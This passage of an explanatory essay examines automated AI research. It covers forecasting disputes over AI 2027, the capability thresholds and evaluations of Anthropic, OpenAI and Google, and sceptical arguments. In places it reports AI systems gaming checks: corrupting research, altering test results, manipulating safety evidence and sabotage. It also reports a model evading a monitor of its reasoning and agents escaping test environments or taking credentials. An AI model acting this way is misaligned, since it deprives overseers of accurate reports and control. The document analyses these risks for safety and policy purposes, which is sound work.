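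The groups disagreed far more about what would happen to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' medians were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when asked to suppose a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. Experts mostly took the acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, whereas superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

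The medians are fragile because so few people took part and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The questions also didn't ask about loss of control itself. But the study suggests that people could agree about the speed of research and still disagree about the danger.

### The dispute over the dates

*AI 2027* came with a computer model that forecast when a company would have a "superhuman coder", meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal criticized the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

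The simpler version of the model uses METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, the horizon started at 15 minutes and doubled every 4.5 months. Lifland required a horizon of ten years for a superhuman coder. In one variant, to which the forecasters gave roughly 40% of the probability, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is then

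4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

With the shrinking doubling times, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. titotal points out that it could start at a nanosecond and still pass a trillion years within that time. The choice of curve also matters before then. If a working year has 2,000 hours, going from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16 doublings. These take about six years if each one takes 4.5 months, but about three years if the doubling times shrink.

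The data aren't enough to choose between such curves. titotal fitted two of them to METR's 11 data points, and both fit about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

The model then shortened the forecast further to account for AI speeding up research. Titotal ran that part backwards and found that it implied AI progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated the effect of AI help at 3–30%. He also found that a widely shared graph of the forecast hadn't come from the model, and Lifland confirmed this.

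The forecasters replied in late 2025 in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They had paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. The problem with the research speed-up was a bug, and fixing it pushed back the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by nine months. Together, the corrections moved the median arrival date under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

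They stood by the faster-than-exponential curve and thought they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite horizon, which an ordinary exponential never reaches. This is a reasonable argument that growth has to speed up at some point if AI gets that good. It doesn't show that the speed-up had begun by 2025, or that 10% per doubling is the right amount.

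titotal also objects to people basing life decisions on a model with so little support. The forecasters reply that people have to make such decisions anyway, and that the alternative to a flawed model is "vibes". But a flawed model can make a guess look better supported than it is. A correction of more than two years is also large for a forecast that originally put the event just over two years away.

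The correction changes the rest of the scenario less. If the superhuman coder arrives in 2029, OpenBrain's staff could still lose track of the work in the same way, though the world would have two more years to prepare.

### How the scenarios compare with 2026

METR found in autumn 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, which can be roughly compared with these forecasts. In *AI 2027*, AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by 1.5 in early 2026 and by about 2 at the start of 2027. With computing power growing as usual, overall progress would then be about 1.25 to 1.5 times as fast as without AI. Anthropic's measured pace was higher than that, and near the top of the 1.5 to 2 times that Aschenbrenner forecast for 2026 or 2027. The match is weaker evidence about automation than it looks, because benchmark scores can also rise faster when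 a company buys more chips or its people have a good idea.

AI 2027 was too cautious about at least one thing, AI hacking. In the scenario, the safety team at the fictional company OpenBrain finds only in January 2027 that its model Agent-2 could hack into other companies' servers if it escaped, and nobody sees it try. In reality, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Nobody can yet compare the part of the scenario in which people lose control with real events, because it begins with a superhuman coder in March 2027.

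## How AI companies define and test for the threshold

A company that promises to act when its AI reaches a dangerous level of capability has to define that level in writing. METR suggested in 2023 that AI companies publish safety policies that do this, and twelve had done so by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon) list automated AI research as a risk. Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but each developer still chooses its own thresholds.

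### The wording since 2023

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It covered autonomy in general, such as whether a model could copy itself and keep running without help. Version 2.0, in October 2024, had a threshold for AI research that a model could reach either by doing the whole job of an entry-level researcher or by dramatically speeding up progress. In March 2025 the company split this into two levels with separate safeguards, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.0 followed in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.4, has a single threshold again and no longer includes the entry-level researcher criterion. The threshold is now met if a model can replace the entire research staff or if progress doubles.

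In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI warned that a self-improving system could bring gains faster than people could "anticipate and react" (quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*). That version grouped AI research with a model's ability to survive and spread on its own, under "model autonomy". Version 2, from April 2025, gives AI self-improvement its own category, with High and Critical levels.

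Google DeepMind has published four versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The framework defines its thresholds, called "Critical Capability Levels", as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes measures against it. The first version gave a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of dangerous acceleration. The second dropped the number and referred to progress substantially faster than in the past.

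The table gives Anthropic's wording from version 3.4, OpenAI's from version 2 and Google's from version 3.0.

| Company and level | Trigger | Baseline | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Models could stand in for all its research scientists and engineers | The cost of those people; AI may cost up to five times as much | Research into much stronger security, logging of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, a published risk report with outside review |
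| Anthropic, acceleration | AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Progress without significant help from AI | As above |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Safeguards before release, security controls during development |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time, sustained for months | OpenAI's pace in 2024 | Safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never releases the model |
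| Google, automation | Models could do the work of any Google team that works on improving AI | Roughly what the team costs | Protection against theft, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google, acceleration | Using AI has made AI progress substantially faster | Historical rates, with no figure | As above |

The companies set different thresholds for how much AI progress must speed up. Anthropic calls for its strongest measures when progress reaches twice its previous pace. OpenAI's Critical level requires five times the previous pace, unless a superhuman research scientist is developed first. Google uses the word "substantial" instead of a number, so its staff would have to decide whether a doubling met the threshold.

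### Replacing researchers and speeding up research

The companies use two kinds of trigger, one based on what a model can do in place of people and the other on how fast the company or the whole field is progressing. OpenAI's High level is a weaker version of the first, since it only requires the AI to be as useful as an extra colleague.

A company could double its pace of research without being able to replace anyone. If AI did 95% of the existing work ten times as fast, research would speed up almost sevenfold, but the company would still need people for the other 5%. Anthropic seems to be in a mild version of this position. According to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

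Conversely, if a laboratory's AI systems could do everything its thousand researchers do, at the same speed and four times the cost, it would meet Anthropic's replacement trigger, because the cost is within a factor of five. But its progress might not speed up at all, particularly if it were short of chips for experiments. The laboratory could even meet the trigger without using the systems, since the trigger depends on what models "would be able to" do.

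The acceleration trigger guards against having too little time to find faults, while the replacement trigger guards against having too few people who follow the work. A company can in principle test for replacement before it relies on a model, but a faster pace takes months to show up in the figures. Anthropic partly avoids this delay by counting expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration.

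In version 3.0 Anthropic described doubling as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and readers asked whether that meant twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1 Anthropic specified that it meant progress. It now gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Since such gains multiply, two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a company that achieves an 81-fold gain in one year has doubled its rate of progress.

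Doubling researchers' productivity would do much less. In Greenblatt's rough conversion, staff who work twice as fast make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. To double progress, they would have to work about 5.3 times as fast:

2/3 × 5.3^0.55 + 1/3 ≈ 2.

With the other exponents that Greenblatt finds plausible, the answer ranges from under 4 to over 20. So even a company that knows exactly how productive its staff are can't tell from that whether it has reached the threshold.

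Anthropic also has to decide why progress doubled. The acceleration counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, as opposed to more staff or more computing power. The definition doesn't specify how to treat the chips that the AI researchers run on. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter whose author works at OpenAI but writes it in a personal capacity, points out that leading laboratories have enormously expanded the computing power they use to run models, as distinct from training them. Much of Anthropic's coding, experiment design and analysis now happens on those chips. If the company doubles its progress by buying more of them to run more AI researchers, it could attribute the gain to automation or to computing power. Counting it as automation seems to fit the threshold's purpose better, since people have less time to check the next model either way.

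### What version 3 changed

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed that when a model reached a capability threshold, it would not go further until it had matching safeguards in place, regardless of what other companies were doing. In version 3, Anthropic separates the measures it plans to take by itself from those it thinks the whole industry needs, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

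Anthropic's reason is that one company's restraint might not make anyone safer. If it stopped to build better safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on leading models. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". An appendix contains commitments that apply if Anthropic can be confident that its competitors are taking similar precautions. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances, and version 3.1 clarifies that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. A company always has that freedom, so the clarification does not replace the old promise.

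The two lists differ greatly at the AI research threshold. On the industry list, a developer should make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states couldn't steal its models and cause a catastrophe, and that no employee, including the chief executive, could misuse them. It should also show that its models don't have dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic adds that AI systems might by then be producing much of the evidence about their own safety, so assessors should consider whether the models have manipulated it.

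Anthropic's own plan has more modest aims. It includes "moonshot" research projects on security and an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for signs of trouble. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits at this threshold to pursue the relevant goals in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic calls these "public goals", not hard commitments, and can change them.

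thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that people relied on the earlier promises when they made important decisions. The author of this newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz, gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break them. In a second post he reads the new version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time. This seems a fair description of the response to the threshold. Some procedures are firmer. Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it states whether it thinks it has crossed the thresholds. If a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the company has cut important information from the public report, at least one outside reviewer without a financial interest in Anthropic must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly.

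Crossing the threshold now mainly guarantees more scrutiny. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models also being dangerous, the board and an independent trust must also approve.

### Why the tests run out

In 2024, METR tested whether AI can do AI research by giving it RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering problems. One problem is to make a piece of code run faster on a chip. Another is to predict from small experiments how best to train a larger model. METR gave the same problems to 61 human experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

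With two hours per problem on RE-Bench, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the people tested. With eight hours, the people were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents of the time were good at trying many ideas quickly but gained less than people did from extra time. Google used RE-Bench in testing Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that the model had not crossed Google's autonomy threshold, according to the AI Agent Index, a database hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

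A low score on a test like this is enough to rule the threshold out, because an AI that can't speed up a small training program almost certainly can't replace a research team. But a high score doesn't show that the model has reached the threshold, because the test problems take hours, have a clear goal and can be scored automatically. Researchers also have to choose their problems, and often can't tell for months whether they chose well.

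Once models get nearly full marks, the tests no longer distinguish a model that is good at short problems from one that could run a laboratory. A company can write harder tests, but a project that takes a team of people three months is expensive to set up and slow to score. Several new models may come out before the company knows how well people do on it, and in the meantime the company still has to decide whether the model it wants to release has reached the threshold.

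Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (its account of how it tested the model) that the model had saturated most of the automated tests for AI research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom thought that better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic ruled that the model had not crossed the threshold then in force. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because of those doubts, it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

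Survey answers can be ambiguous, as Greenblatt pointed out, because "four times as productive" can mean several things. Respondents may also be biased, since they work for the company and may own shares in it. But they see the model fail at real work, which no short test shows.

Companies have also built internal indices. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index puts the share of its AI research work that Claude "leads" at 26%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that this share was below 1% in February 2026, and that by August AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. Claude didn't have full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured, which suggests the replacement trigger is still some way off. The index can't show whether the acceleration trigger has been met, because it measures who does the work, not how fast the work goes.

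To measure the speed of AI progress, Anthropic combines many benchmark scores into one number and looks at how steeply it rises from model to model. This measure is closer to what the threshold is about. But the fitted slope depends on a handful of models, and the company still has to judge how much of any change in the slope came from AI.

### OpenAI rates a model High

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reported that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the High level in AI self-improvement. On 17 November, OpenAI published the card for GPT-6.2, which comes in two versions, Astra for the hardest projects and the cheaper Sol for everyday work. It rated Astra High and Sol below High. thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement in the card that Astra is the first model it has released externally to reach that level, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached it earlier.

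OpenAI used five tests:

- finding out why a failed OpenAI research experiment went wrong, from its code and logs
- writing a small program that runs faster on an OpenAI chip than an existing one and gives the same output
- reducing the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy
- improving an already-trained model at a given task, with limited time and computing power
- training a model on competition data and ranking its predictions against reference solutions

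The first two tests are for an initial stage of assessment and the other three are for a second stage. Mowshowitz describes the jump in the score for training a small model as huge. He doesn't think the five tests give a full picture, but considers them good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model.

The ratings have to rely heavily on that experience, because the High level is about how much the model helps OpenAI's researchers compared with a mid-career engineer, and none of the five tests measures that. The tests are more like RE-Bench than like working with a colleague. Astra and Sol also score very close together on OpenAI's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, although several other tests separate them clearly. The line between the two ratings therefore reflects a judgement about which results matter.

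The card describes two main ways a model this good at research could cause harm. First, it might corrupt research that later decisions depend on, for example by altering test results, producing unsuitable training data or giving a misleading account of an experiment. Each contribution could look like ordinary work and do no immediate damage, but if it got past the automated checks and human reviewers, it could weaken the safety measures on later models. Second, research agents might get hold of passwords or the model's own files and operate without authorisation.

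In response, OpenAI says it has expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened the containment around internal training and testing. It has also restricted access to versions of Astra that refuse fewer requests. Mowshowitz calls these steps "not nothing" but doubts they would be enough when it mattered most. One reason for doubt is that, according to the same card, Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning.

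OpenAI deserves some credit for the High rating, since it could have used the ambiguity of the tests to rate Astra just below that level. But the rating probably added little to OpenAI's obligations, because both models had already reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which calls for safeguards at least as strict.

Google has made no such announcement. Google DeepMind last updated the model card for Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026, according to its *Model cards* page. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that the card lists both machine learning research thresholds, automation and acceleration, as "CCL not reached". FutureSearch estimated about a 31% chance that Google would report a crossing before the end of 2027.

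### Anthropic's rulings and METR's reviews

Two weeks after its ruling on Opus 4.6, Anthropic published version 3 of its policy and its first Risk Report. In the report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, in AI or any other field, was very low. METR reviewed this part of the report, with access to some unpublished material, and found that the evidence didn't support the conclusion.

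METR thought the staff survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a survey this small. The more serious objection was that Anthropic had overlooked a possibility in its argument: AI could speed up research substantially well before it automated all of it, and this could also be dangerous.

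METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field. Evidence of this kind is convincing for a model that has been in use for months, but it can't help a company assess a new model before anyone outside has used it, or one it keeps for its own researchers.

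In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez recounts that Anthropic again said in its August Risk Report that it didn't believe its models had reached the line. As in its first review, METR questioned the methods but affirmed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. However, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold sooner than it had acknowledged. These findings are compatible, because an early-warning threshold should be crossed while the risk is still low.

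Anthropic was by then preparing to sell shares to the public. A few days before METR published its measurement of the company's pace, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document in which an American company describes its business and risks to investors. Hyperdimensional reports that Anthropic disclosed it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Companies list many possible risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so "may" doesn't imply any particular probability, but "imminently" is harder to explain as routine caution.

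On 5 November METR published an estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) includes her comment.

She may well be right, but METR's figures don't settle it. METR thinks the true rate could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the old one, and the threshold is in the middle of that range. METR also compared the present with March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest progress over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. If AI was already helping in 2025, METR's baseline is too high and its estimate understates the acceleration. If Anthropic had an unusually fast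 stretch before then, the threshold is higher than METR's baseline suggests. METR's estimate is also for well-specified tasks, whereas the threshold is about AI capabilities in aggregate.

Anthropic will have to decide for itself whether its models have reached the threshold. In his post on the day of METR's report, McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say exactly how much. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of progress inside Anthropic and where the company stands against its policy, together with new safety and security measures. Until then, Anthropic's published position was still its August statement that its models had not reached the threshold.

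## The argument that automating AI research is not a special threshold

Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold only matters if the threshold is in the right place. Many people who expect a lot from AI think it's in the wrong place. Some expect automated AI research to come slowly or to stall. Others think it would have little effect on the outcome even if it came tomorrow, because what matters happens outside the laboratory.

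### Capabilities have no effect until someone uses them

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects. They argue that its benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Many steps lie between development and deployment, and at each one companies, users and governments can slow down or change course. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore worry less about how fast capabilities grow.

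Narayanan described the steps in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a keynote he gave to machine learning researchers that July. Models gain a capability, companies turn it into products, early users learn to work with them, and finally whole organisations rearrange themselves. The last step is the slowest. Factory owners first tried to simply replace their steam engines with electricity, which didn't work, and they took 40 years to work out that they should reorganise the whole factory around the assembly line. Narayanan expects adapting to AI to take decades too. He and Kapoor give the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered them, less than 1% of users used them on any given day.

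Narayanan and Kapoor think self-improvement wouldn't remove these delays, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. A model that improved its own training code still wouldn't have a licence to practise medicine, or data on how patients respond to a new drug. Its developers would have to wait for failures in real use and learn from them, and the public might not want to be guinea pigs, as Cotra summarises Narayanan's view in their conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can keep control of AI systems without first aligning them, and that doing so isn't particularly hard.

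Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He and his colleagues expect a self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years and to end with models so capable that any list of things AI can't do becomes irrelevant. This does little to answer someone who doubts that capability alone can overcome the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the reply mostly doesn't address their argument.

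A more specific problem for their argument is that an AI company can deploy a model to its own researchers without customers or a new factory layout, and with few regulators involved. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, point out that AI systems doing research inside a laboratory have an insider's access to its most sensitive code, data and models. Anyone who compromised such a system could subtly influence later models. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect hospitals and law firms to change gradually, but it offers much less protection where the developer is also the first user.

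An AI that was excellent at AI research would need other abilities to have much effect outside the company. Some participants in the 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe found it self-evident that it would have them. Others thought the company would have to gather data for each new field, or let the AI learn there by trial and error. There would then be a lag between automation inside the company and large effects outside it, which would give governments time to respond. The lag would help less if nobody outside knew it had begun. Toner and colleagues warn that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems started operating in the world.

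### Research is a small part of the economy

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that people expect too much from automated research of any kind. They start with American labour productivity, the value that an hour of work produces, which grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Official statistics attribute about 0.2 percentage points of that to privately funded research. Erdil and Barnett double the figure to include public research, and

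0.4 / 1.9 ≈ 21%,

so research explains only about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more and better equipment. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. If the aim is to produce economic value, they reason, it makes sense to automate whatever people currently get paid the most for in total, and that is ordinary work.

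They also expect AI to take over research late. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six required nothing but abstract reasoning. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. The other eight involve physical work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI that could do the whole job could probably already do many ordinary jobs. The public would therefore have lived through several waves of automation before AI transformed science, and politicians would almost certainly have noticed them. This is the part of the argument most relevant to loss of control, because it predicts a long and very visible warning.

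Erdil later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, according to the description of the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. He therefore has a stake in broad automation, much as Aschenbrenner does in AGI.

Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI researchers, who rarely handle toxic materials. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why AI research might be among the first jobs to be automated. AI researchers earn so much that replacing them would pay even if the AI were expensive to run. AI companies know the work well, have records of it to train on, and face little regulation. In research, one brilliant idea can make up for a hundred bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to get nearly every operation right. The reply acknowledges that Erdil and Barnett have thought about all this more.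 But Narayanan, who has no wish to defend the threshold, said in 2026 that the question of how to adapt to AI was reaching software engineers and AI researchers first. That fits the reply better than the order Erdil and Barnett expect.

Their claim about value could be right and still have little bearing on control. In a comment on a forum copy of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Barnett explained that the thesis is about economic output, which automating research alone would raise by much less than automating labour broadly. The few thousand people at leading AI companies account for very little of a country's output, but they determine what the next model can do. The Effective Altruism Forum reply similarly argues that automating a few strategic fields, such as AI, chip design and weapons, might add more to a country's power than a much bigger consumer economy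 would.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that automating AI research wouldn't speed up AI progress dramatically, because research requires both thought and computing power for experiments. Whether this is right doesn't depend on their arguments about the rest of the economy.

### Iron makes iron

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, argues in *Iron Makes Iron* (November 2026) that technologies have normally helped to make their successors throughout history. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, and railways carried the materials for laying more railways. He calls this "weak recursion", in which a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. It is weak only by comparison with "strong recursion", in which a technology "can autonomously plan and execute the development of its successor". As far as anyone knows, strong recursion has never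 happened. Even people don't do it, since each generation adds to what the next one knows but doesn't design its brains.

METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Ball considers this good evidence of weak recursion but almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that very often the people specifying them were human researchers following goals set by managers. Sarma and colleagues support his main point, since they found no publicly disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

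He calls it a bad idea for companies to hand their development over to AI, however useful the AI is, and would support laws worldwide to keep people in control of AI development in practice as well as in name. He also favours outside evaluators inside the largest companies, audits, and disclosure of worrying incidents. But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI because he thinks it would give up too much, including progress in medicine. His employer, OpenAI, has an interest in keeping weak recursion legal. It also wants a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which might conflict with his rule against handing over development, depending on how much of the planning people kept.

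The distinction is useful, but it is about who plans the work, while the argument about lost time depends on how fast the work goes. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes a different disagreement over terms. Some people use "recursive self-improvement" whenever a model's abilities help to improve models at all, and others only when the effect is strong enough. If strength is the measure, a laboratory could have a very strong feedback loop, and too little time to fix its faults, while people still chose every goal.

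Ball accepts that weak recursion could bring faster gains over the next year or so than anyone has seen, and that these could make the best systems much riskier in fields like chemistry and cryptography. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, whom Transformer interviewed, thinks a burst of progress would cut the time for dealing with every other AI risk, just when "it's most important to go slowly and cautiously". Davidson has a much more powerful loop in mind than the one METR measured, but weak recursion would also reduce the time available.

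The comparison with iron is also imperfect because AI systems can take over more of a laboratory's decisions every year, whereas better iron never took over any of the smith's. Weak recursion could therefore turn into strong recursion without anyone deciding that it should.

### What improves, if there is no "self"?

Salvaggio, who asked what the "self" in self-improvement is, doubts that AI systems are anywhere near that point. He attributes much of the recent progress to training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. A model can excel at these problems without getting better at choosing what to investigate. He also expects a closed loop to stagnate, because the agents are copies of one model and tend to converge on the same ideas without fresh input.

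His best evidence is a small experiment from summer 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026). Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design each study, carry it out and interpret the results. They managed the engineering, but they made poor use of feedback and kept going when an approach had obviously failed. The papers' own authors graded the agents' work and rejected the results in both cases.

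In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, calls the idea that AI will start producing better and better AIs by itself "nonsense". He points out that programs have been refining their own performance for decades, but that doing the research for a more powerful successor is far harder. An AI would have to improve its own training and hardware, then test the result exhaustively in the real world. Live Science also describes a recent experiment in which an AI system tried out training methods on a language model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). After four rounds, the model did modestly better on a benchmark, which seems a long way from designing a successor.

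These are good reasons to think that full automation hasn't arrived. They are weaker evidence about later models, and Salvaggio expects believers to reply that nobody claimed today's models could do it. More importantly, both he and Bentley set conditions that the danger argument doesn't require. A laboratory that buys its chips from others and keeps a few human research leaders can still advance its research faster than it can check it, even if its AI systems have no self and still need people to complete the loop. Dependence on human expertise does protect the laboratory as long as the experts follow the work, but the concern is that they will stop following it well before the laboratory stops employing them.

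### Where to draw the line

Automation also comes in degrees. In February 2026, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that automation was unlikely to happen in "one recognizably discrete event" and in some sense was happening already. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that people might hand over responsibility so gradually that there would never be an obvious last model built by humans. Company policies lend this some support, since Anthropic and OpenAI set their acceleration thresholds at different levels and nothing in the technology makes either level the natural choice.

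Another ability might also cause loss of control first. An AI that is good at hacking could escape from its developer without speeding up research. OpenAI had already placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity when it gave the model its first High rating for self-improvement. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counts three major incidents by early September in which agents got out of their test environments. Anyone who watched only for automated research would have missed this risk.

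Supporters of the threshold can accept nearly all of this. A threshold can be useful even if risk rises gradually, just as a speed limit is useful although no particular speed makes driving suddenly dangerous. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by both sides, the *AI 2027* team says it also expects continuous progress, but with rapid acceleration around the time AI automates AI research.

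By Amdahl's law, the tasks that AI can't yet do limit the overall speed of research. Steady progress in automating tasks could therefore produce a sudden speedup as the last ones are automated, if the AI is very fast and there is enough computing power.

Outsiders might not realize that AI research is close to being fully automated. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from engineering, through running experiments and having ideas, up to setting the direction of research. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two, and warn that there may be little data on AI's progress at these tasks until shortly before full automation.

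A company can also set separate thresholds for hacking and for automated AI research, and most of the large developers do. Research differs from hacking in that faster research brings other dangerous abilities sooner, including hacking. Automating research isn't the only way to lose control, and it may not be the earliest, but that doesn't make it unimportant.

### Why more data may not settle it

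People on both sides of these arguments look at the same companies and test results. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants often talked past each other because they pictured automation proceeding in different ways. Some expected AI to take over more and more of the work, with each improvement speeding up the next. Others also expected AI to take over more and more, but thought extra research would yield too little to keep the process going. Still others expected some tasks to remain hard to automate, or people to keep finding new work that AI couldn't yet do.

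Full and partial automation of AI research can look identical early on. Suppose there are two laboratories where AI does any task it masters ten times as fast as people. In one, AI eventually masters every task, while in the other it never masters a fifth of the work.

| Share of the easier work and the rest that AI could take over so far | Speed-up if nothing resists | Speed-up if a fifth resists |
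|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 5.3 | stuck at 3.6 |
| 100% | 10 | stuck at 3.6 |

Every measurement is the same in both laboratories until AI does 80% of the work. Up to that point, an observer of the second laboratory would have seen only acceleration.

An apparent obstacle does not settle the matter either. At the time of the workshop, the best models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. To people who expected slow progress, this suggested that the models lacked general intelligence. People who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer, and predict that models would catch up quickly once someone improved it. Similarly, when AI takes over more tasks, those who expect fast progress think this will help automate the rest, while those who expect slow progress suspect that these tasks were the easiest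 to describe and check.

It would suggest a lasting role for people if researchers kept having to take on new kinds of work that AI couldn't do. If AI systems began to learn unfamiliar tasks from much less data, it would be harder to argue that skill at AI research won't carry over to work outside the laboratory. Despite their differences, the participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that preparations should start now.

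### "Not fast" and "not pivotal"

Sceptics make two claims that are easy to confuse: that automating AI research won't bring a sudden acceleration, and that it is the wrong threshold. Bentley and Salvaggio doubt that AI can do the work, while Erdil and Barnett expect a shortage of computing power to hold progress back. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. These arguments support only the first claim. If they are right, the threshold may be a long way off, or less dramatic to cross.

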